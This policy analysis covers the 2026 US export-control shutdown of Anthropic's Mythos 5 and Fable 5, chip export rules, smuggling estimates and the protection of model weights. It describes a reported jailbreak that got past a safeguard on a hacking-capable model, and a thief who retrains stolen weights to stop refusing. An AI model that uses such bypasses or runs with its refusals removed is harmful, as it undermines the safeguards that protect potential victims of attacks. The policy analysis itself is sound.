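At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening and left its older models running.

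Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

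### How one letter reached every customer

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations, which mostly rely on a public list that companies use to check which destinations require a licence for their product. The Biden administration had added an entry for model weights to the list in January 2025, but Trump's officials had said they would not enforce it.

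The Bureau can also send an "is informed" letter, telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Officials had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows a licence requirement when an item is at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

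The deemed-export rule extended the restriction to people inside the United States, because it treats a release to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. The rule exempts citizens and lawful permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Under Commerce's interpretation, Anthropic would be exporting Fable 5 to Canada if a Canadian engineer on such a visa typed a question into the model in Seattle.

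Anthropic could apply for licences, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers reached Fable 5 through other companies' software. If a Canadian engineer used a hospital's scheduling program that sent requests to Fable 5, Anthropic might see only the hospital's account. Because violations carried criminal and civil penalties, switching off the models for everyone was the safe way to comply.

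### Whether using a model is an export

Model weights fit the law fairly well, because a person who copies them has the technology itself. Fable 5's customers sent prompts to Anthropic's servers and received answers, but never received the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

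The essay cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release. It also uses object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a comparison. Giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Mayer Brown adds that three of the Bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to remote access. House members evidently thought the Bureau needed more authority.

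Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But if object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could reconstruct the source code from it, it is hard to see why ordinary use of a model should count as a release just because someone could distill the model.

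Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers a better theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information might be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received it. This theory supports controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block them.

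The other difficulty is that the military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the danger from foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented. The interim-controls provision applies to technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Unless officials had already identified models like these through the interagency process, the interim-controls provision gives the letter weak support.

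Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau's decisions from the usual statutory route to judicial review, so a challenger must argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued both, claiming in part that the model and its answers are "informational materials" protected from control. Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to vacate.

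Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" before the letter became public. Now that the text is available, that judgement looks right for the weights and perhaps for some of the model's answers, but it is much harder to defend for all use of the model by foreigners.

### The jailbreak and the evidence

Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days after Lutnick sent it. 凤凰网科技's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's copy, noted that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Journalists have quoted the operative words of the 26 June letter, and Reuters saw the 30 June letter. Lutnick announced the withdrawal on X. The public can therefore read most of the legal instructions but little of the evidence behind them.

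Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to a single-source report, officials also feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic denied that officials had ever raised this with it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

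Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account on the day of the shutdown. It said the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

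By 30 June Anthropic had tested this claim more thoroughly. It confirmed that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

If those results are right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But the results don't show what a skilled attacker might have achieved by using the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has not published enough for outsiders to check. Amazon's researchers might have chosen simple flaws because the technique could reach nothing harder, or because simple flaws were enough to prove that the safeguard had failed.

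Independent experts mostly took Anthropic's side. The Atlantic Council reported that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making the same point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said this kind of information is far more valuable to defenders than to attackers, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*.

Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his Bureau had done the analysis, he said that another part of Commerce, CAISI, was responsible for that assessment. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, Kessler's explanation is hard to accept. But only Anthropic has described CAISI's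 opinion, and officials had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### The terms of release

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to three things. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists them from Reuters' account:

- to be proactive in finding and dealing with security risks
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
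- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic published a longer list of its own:

- early government access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and participation in the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws
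- dedicated teams and computing power for joint research
- work with other companies on a shared, voluntary security standard

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 would resist other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

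Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which of these changes persuaded officials. Another developer could copy all of them and still not know whether it had done enough.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other by the president's science adviser, wanted the model to go first to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

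OpenAI agreed and, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, opened a preview to about 20 organisations on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected that this kind of process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others, and said it should not become the long-term default. It had accepted the arrangement as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the company set the public launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

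The official was formally right, in that nobody is known to have sent OpenAI an order. But OpenAI had just seen Commerce take a competitor's models off the market. Fear of similar treatment cannot fully explain why OpenAI consented, because Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown.

OpenAI's customers waited about two weeks for a product they had never used, while a few partners tried it, but Anthropic's customers lost one they had already built into their work. A limited launch is therefore the less disruptive safeguard if officials know about the danger in time. However, the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy.

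### Benefits and costs as a safeguard

Within hours of Lutnick's letter, and three days after the launch, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. New legislation or an ordinary rule would have taken months.

Defenders lost access along with everyone else. The Glasswing partners had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems, and the approved ones had to stop for two weeks. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let those researchers use Mythos 5 again, but the licence requirement for Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, stayed in place until 30 June.

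Allied countries learned that Washington could cut off an American service their companies relied on. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, thought the criticism unfair because the models were also unavailable in the United States. The restriction on foreigners was probably a by-product of using export law. That is a good answer to the claim that Washington meant to cut Europe off, but a European hospital choosing a supplier still has to plan for another shutdown.

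The threat of export controls could strengthen or weaken voluntary testing. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. This gives developers a reason to take part in the review, but also a reason to reveal as little as possible during it. The Atlantic Council says companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a flaw that could take a product offline, since the warning in June came from a business partner.

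### The defence and the criticism

The case for the action rests on what officials knew on 12 June. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told them that a safeguard on a model exceptionally capable at hacking could be bypassed, and by their account Anthropic had refused to withdraw the model. No statute allowed them to block a release, and the voluntary framework wasn't due until August. Export controls were available immediately and easy to reverse, while the harm from a successful attack on a hospital or power grid would be hard to undo. IAPP is similarly charitable, suggesting that the action was a contested safety measure carried out with the wrong legal instrument.

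Critics answer that the measure could not have achieved its purpose. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could do the same work with GPT-5.5, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of comparable ability. The R Street Institute added that every model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a withdrawal, officials could withdraw any frontier model whenever they chose.

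That leaves room for favouritism. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate ban, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. This does not prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility, and his quick withdrawal of the controls is some evidence that he did not. But without published reasons, outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

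The defence is persuasive for the first few days, when officials had a credible warning and little time to check it. It is weaker for the next two weeks, when they could have compared Fable 5 with other models and published a short explanation.

### Discretion or a statutory process

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop a release. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models found unacceptably risky in that testing, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The dispute is therefore mostly about who should make that decision, on what evidence, and whether it can be appealed.

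Hoefer worries that individual enforcement decisions may add up to a rule that nobody proposed or debated. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, made a related complaint that policy was being set by private letter. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the Bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

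As an alternative, the Atlantic Council proposes that Commerce publish its criteria for restricting a released model, including the notice period and a route of appeal, and that Congress then put them into law. The Bureau could act only on a written finding from CAISI. An emergency order would also need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

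The expiry date would have made no difference in June, since Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. The written finding would have mattered much more, but requiring it to show ongoing harm seems too strict. Nobody has publicly identified an attack that used the jailbreak, so officials could not have met that standard. They would have to wait for the first victims even if they had excellent evidence of a serious danger. A requirement to show likely and severe harm would still make officials justify the controls in writing, but would let them act before anyone was harmed.

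Any such standard needs a way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic is drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. It might score high on how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, because asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. A regulator would therefore have to decide how much each score counts, and companies that sell models should not decide that alone.

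Mayer Brown suggests a smaller reform that needs no new law. The Bureau has a temporary category, 0Y521, for sensitive items not yet on its main list. It could use that category to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so every developer would face the same ones. This would make the criteria more predictable, though it would not settle whether remote use counts as an export.

### The November rule

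The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, but it covers advanced chips and servers and does not codify the June letter's control on access to models. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule targets remote computing arrangements that get around existing restrictions. Chips are a firmer basis for control than chatbot answers because they are physical goods already on the export list. Even so, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the Bureau's authority, since the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations.

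The same rule formally removed Biden's unenforced entry for model weights from the control list, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The change makes it harder to predict when a model will need a licence. Lutnick did not rely on that entry in June, so its removal does not prevent Commerce from sending a similar letter to another company.

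## Keeping chips and model weights from rivals

The November rule is the latest in a series of chip controls that began in October 2022. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. The government can slow a rival by deciding who may buy these chips, without telling American AI developers what to do at home. But the controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, and the administration has tightened and loosened them several times.

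### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. Slower chips can also need one if their performance is high relative to their silicon area.

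Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay below these limits. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but its memory is very fast, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users. The Bureau has since also taken memory speed into account.

An exporter's chance of getting a required licence depends on the review policy. Officials turn down almost every application under a "presumption of denial", while "case-by-case review" gives the exporter a real chance because they weigh each application.

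The Bureau also considers who will receive the chips. Organisations on its Entity List need a licence for most American technology, and an exporter must not ignore signs that a buyer is acting for someone else. In September 2025 the Bureau extended these restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed organisation. That November, after trade talks with China, it suspended the extension for a year, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). A subsidiary that was not itself on the list could then buy again.

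Prosecutors usually get involved only after the chips are gone. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with diverting servers to China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026) distinguishes two figures that other accounts often confuse. A middleman company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, but prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025. They also allege that the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced another arrest, over servers worth more than $300 million that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore. None of these defendants has been convicted.

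### From the diffusion rule to licensed sales

Biden's last chip rule, the "diffusion rule" published in January 2025, would have governed sales worldwide, favouring 18 close allies and giving most other countries a limited allocation. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, Jeffrey Kessler told the Bureau's enforcement staff to ignore it. Officials thus dropped the limits on friendly countries, but they kept up the pressure on China. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* says the Bureau also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law.

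They were less consistent about Nvidia's sales to China itself. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it agreed to grant licences. Nvidia and AMD then agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China, a deal that CSET summarised as softer controls in exchange for money. The payment raised a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

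For the more powerful H200, the administration used a tariff instead. The chips are made in Taiwan and must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can charge a 25% import duty. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff has the same performance thresholds as the new licensing policy.

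The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the first limit, at about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both. An exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

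- the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers
- the buyer will screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment

Trump's deregulation order, Executive Order 14192, requires agencies to find ten rules to repeal for every new one. The Bureau claimed an exemption for the H200 rule, which loosened a security control, on the grounds that the rule's "primary direct benefit is to improve national security".

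The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, doubts that exporters can honestly meet the condition on factory capacity. Chip factories and memory suppliers had more orders than they could fill in 2026, and Nvidia reportedly moved H200 capacity to its new Vera Rubin chips to satisfy American demand. IFP concludes that the 250,000 H200s already made for China probably displaced chips for American buyers.

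The Chinese government then limited sales more than the Bureau's conditions did. By May 2026 Commerce had reportedly approved ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Chinese officials discouraged the purchases, partly because they wanted companies to buy domestic chips. They also reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities because the chips had to pass through American territory, a route that let Washington collect its payment.

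Some chips did arrive later. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Intermediaries may have acquired many of the others.

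On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason. By then China had received far fewer chips through licensed sales than American officials were willing to allow.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without owning chips or bringing them into China. It can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and download the finished model. The November rule limits this by requiring a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

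WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the diffusion rule let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence. Data centres already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date. Those that provide Chinese customers only with systems for recommending products or content do not need one if they report to the Bureau.

The Bureau also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

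The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue the following year. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, American export policy currently affects who buys Nvidia's chips more than how many it sells.

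### Denying computing power or selling dependence

Officials who tighten the controls and officials who loosen them both appeal to national security, but they have different theories of it.

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that computing power limits how many advanced models a country can train and how widely it can use them, so each chip kept from China preserves part of the American lead. If they are right, we would expect Chinese companies to be short of computing power, to pay high prices or break the law to get American chips, and to find no adequate domestic substitute for years.

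Supporters of dependence would rather have the world build on American technology. A customer whose engineers and software rely on Nvidia has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then loses revenue it needs to improve. Kessler defended the H200 policy this way in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped selling the older chip while withholding newer ones would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. If this theory is right, Chinese companies will choose American chips when allowed to, and bans will speed up Huawei's progress.

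In July 2025, Trump applied the dependence theory to the rest of the world with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. The order created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre services, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can support selected packages with diplomacy, loans and loan guarantees, but the packages must still comply with export controls.

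A government can sell chips to Brazil while refusing them to China, so the export programme doesn't contradict the theory of denying chips to rivals. The two policies conflict when a third country is both a promising market and a smuggling route, as the government evidently thinks Malaysia is. They also conflict over China, where every H200 sale weakens the policy of denial in the hope of making China more dependent on American chips.

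### Smuggling, Chinese production and the compute gap

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2025, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers the whole period to the end of 2025. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", meaning a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Indictments and investigative journalism pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch put the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total computing power.

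Trade records offer limited evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. False declarations could explain the difference, but so could honest differences in how the two countries classify goods, and not every server contains restricted chips.

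The research group C4ADS (2026) looked for individual transactions and found much less: 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, and at least 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutes. It counted only what appeared in public documents, so these figures confirm that smuggling happens but don't show its scale.

The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the highest recent estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted that into between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips by dividing by the power rating of a single chip. That count is probably too high, because servers also use power for processors, networking and cooling. With these included, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply just over a million, which is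 within Epoch's range. Epoch's estimate deserves the most weight because Epoch states its evidence and uncertainty.

Smuggling estimates also leave out rented chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power (Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). That is a serious leak, but licensing decisions can matter just as much, since 600,000 H200s would provide about as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

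Chinese factories have not filled the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. It assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because each chip is weaker and Nvidia's output is growing faster. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, and the later figures are forecasts. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions allegations that Huawei also got chips from abroad, using front companies to obtain more than two million from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

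IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Georgia Adamson, an IFP researcher, calculated that ending all American chip exports and smuggling to China in 2026 would give the United States 31 times as much new computing power as China, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Nobody expects to achieve such a complete ban, so her figure is best read as an upper limit on the advantage the United States could gain by denying China chips.

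This evidence fits the denial theory's predictions well. Expansión also reports that only two of 22 notable Chinese models were trained on Chinese chips, and that black-market prices had doubled within months. Supporters of the dependence theory correctly predicted that Chinese companies would want American chips, but not that Beijing would hold the chips back. They can reply that Beijing learned from years of American bans not to rely on Nvidia. That may be true, but then dependence would be hard to restore now.

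One problem with denying chips to rivals is that a large gap in computing power has not produced an equally large gap in model capability. Sacks put the American lead in models at only six to nine months. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, or learning from American models.

### Location verification and the bills in Congress

The replica servers in the Supermicro case are a good reason to check chips electronically. In the method researchers favour, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity that a replica could not supply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Transformer's *Chip location verification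 is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would work less well, because its signals barely penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake.

The test can confirm a chip's location, but it can't prove that the chip has moved. A slow reply might mean that the chip has moved or that the network is busy, and a smuggler can disconnect the chip so that it sends no reply. In either case, the investigator has a lead but doesn't know where the chip is.

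IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and the method's shortcomings as significant. It still considered signal checks, backed by physical inspections, the best option. It called for an independent body certified by the Bureau to run the system, since a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in reporting its own customers.

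The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory by directing Commerce to require a tracking or inventory mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who can predict an inspection can prepare for it. The alleged use of replicas makes that a reasonable worry.

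Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches" and "backdoors", which would let someone remotely disable a chip or secretly access it. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill's text bars reading it as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that impairs a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him "of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

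On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold, and that Nvidia named no penalty for refusing. Nvidia runs the system itself, which CSET's researchers advised against. Still, it is hard to argue after this announcement that chips can't be tracked.

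Congress had already tried to restrict sales in 2025, when Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese ones. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia had much less success a year later.

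In early December congressional leaders agreed to include three bills in the annual defence package:

- The AI Overwatch Act, which Banks now sponsors, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against remote access.
- The Chip Security Act would require the tracking described above.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chip-making machines to China, and would have the administration apply controls abroad after a period of negotiation. Companies could still service machines already in China, but only with American permission.

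Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump had to sign it. The Overwatch Act would leave H200 sales to case-by-case review, so it would write into law the administration's current distinction between older and newer chips, at least temporarily.

### Protecting model weights

Chip controls lose much of their value if a rival can steal a finished model. The thief avoids the cost of training and needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it.

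Stealing a model's weights also defeats most of the safeguards in earlier sections. These safeguards depend on the model staying on the developer's servers, where the developer can suspend a customer's account, block dangerous requests and give defenders early access. A thief who runs a copy elsewhere can ignore these controls and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Nobody can withdraw a stolen copy, even though the government could withdraw Fable 5 within hours.

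Because model weights are large files, developers can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying would take about 93 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

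In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the government, identified 38 ways to attack a developer. They also defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
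| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The jump from SL3 to SL4 is particularly important for American policy because most of the concern is about China, and SL3 protects a developer mainly against criminals.

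The government has offered AI developers help with security, which they are free to decline, but has not set a required level of security. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, Trump told the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support.

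Congress has gone a little further through military contracts. Section 1513 of the defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write security standards for the AI it buys and to apply them to contractors. The standards must cover risks such as theft, tampering and insider threats. They could improve security at every laboratory that wants military work, but they would not apply to developers without a contract, even those with valuable weights.

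### Copying a model through its answers

A rival that cannot steal a model's weights can try distillation, which means training its own model on that model's answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful. The rival still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

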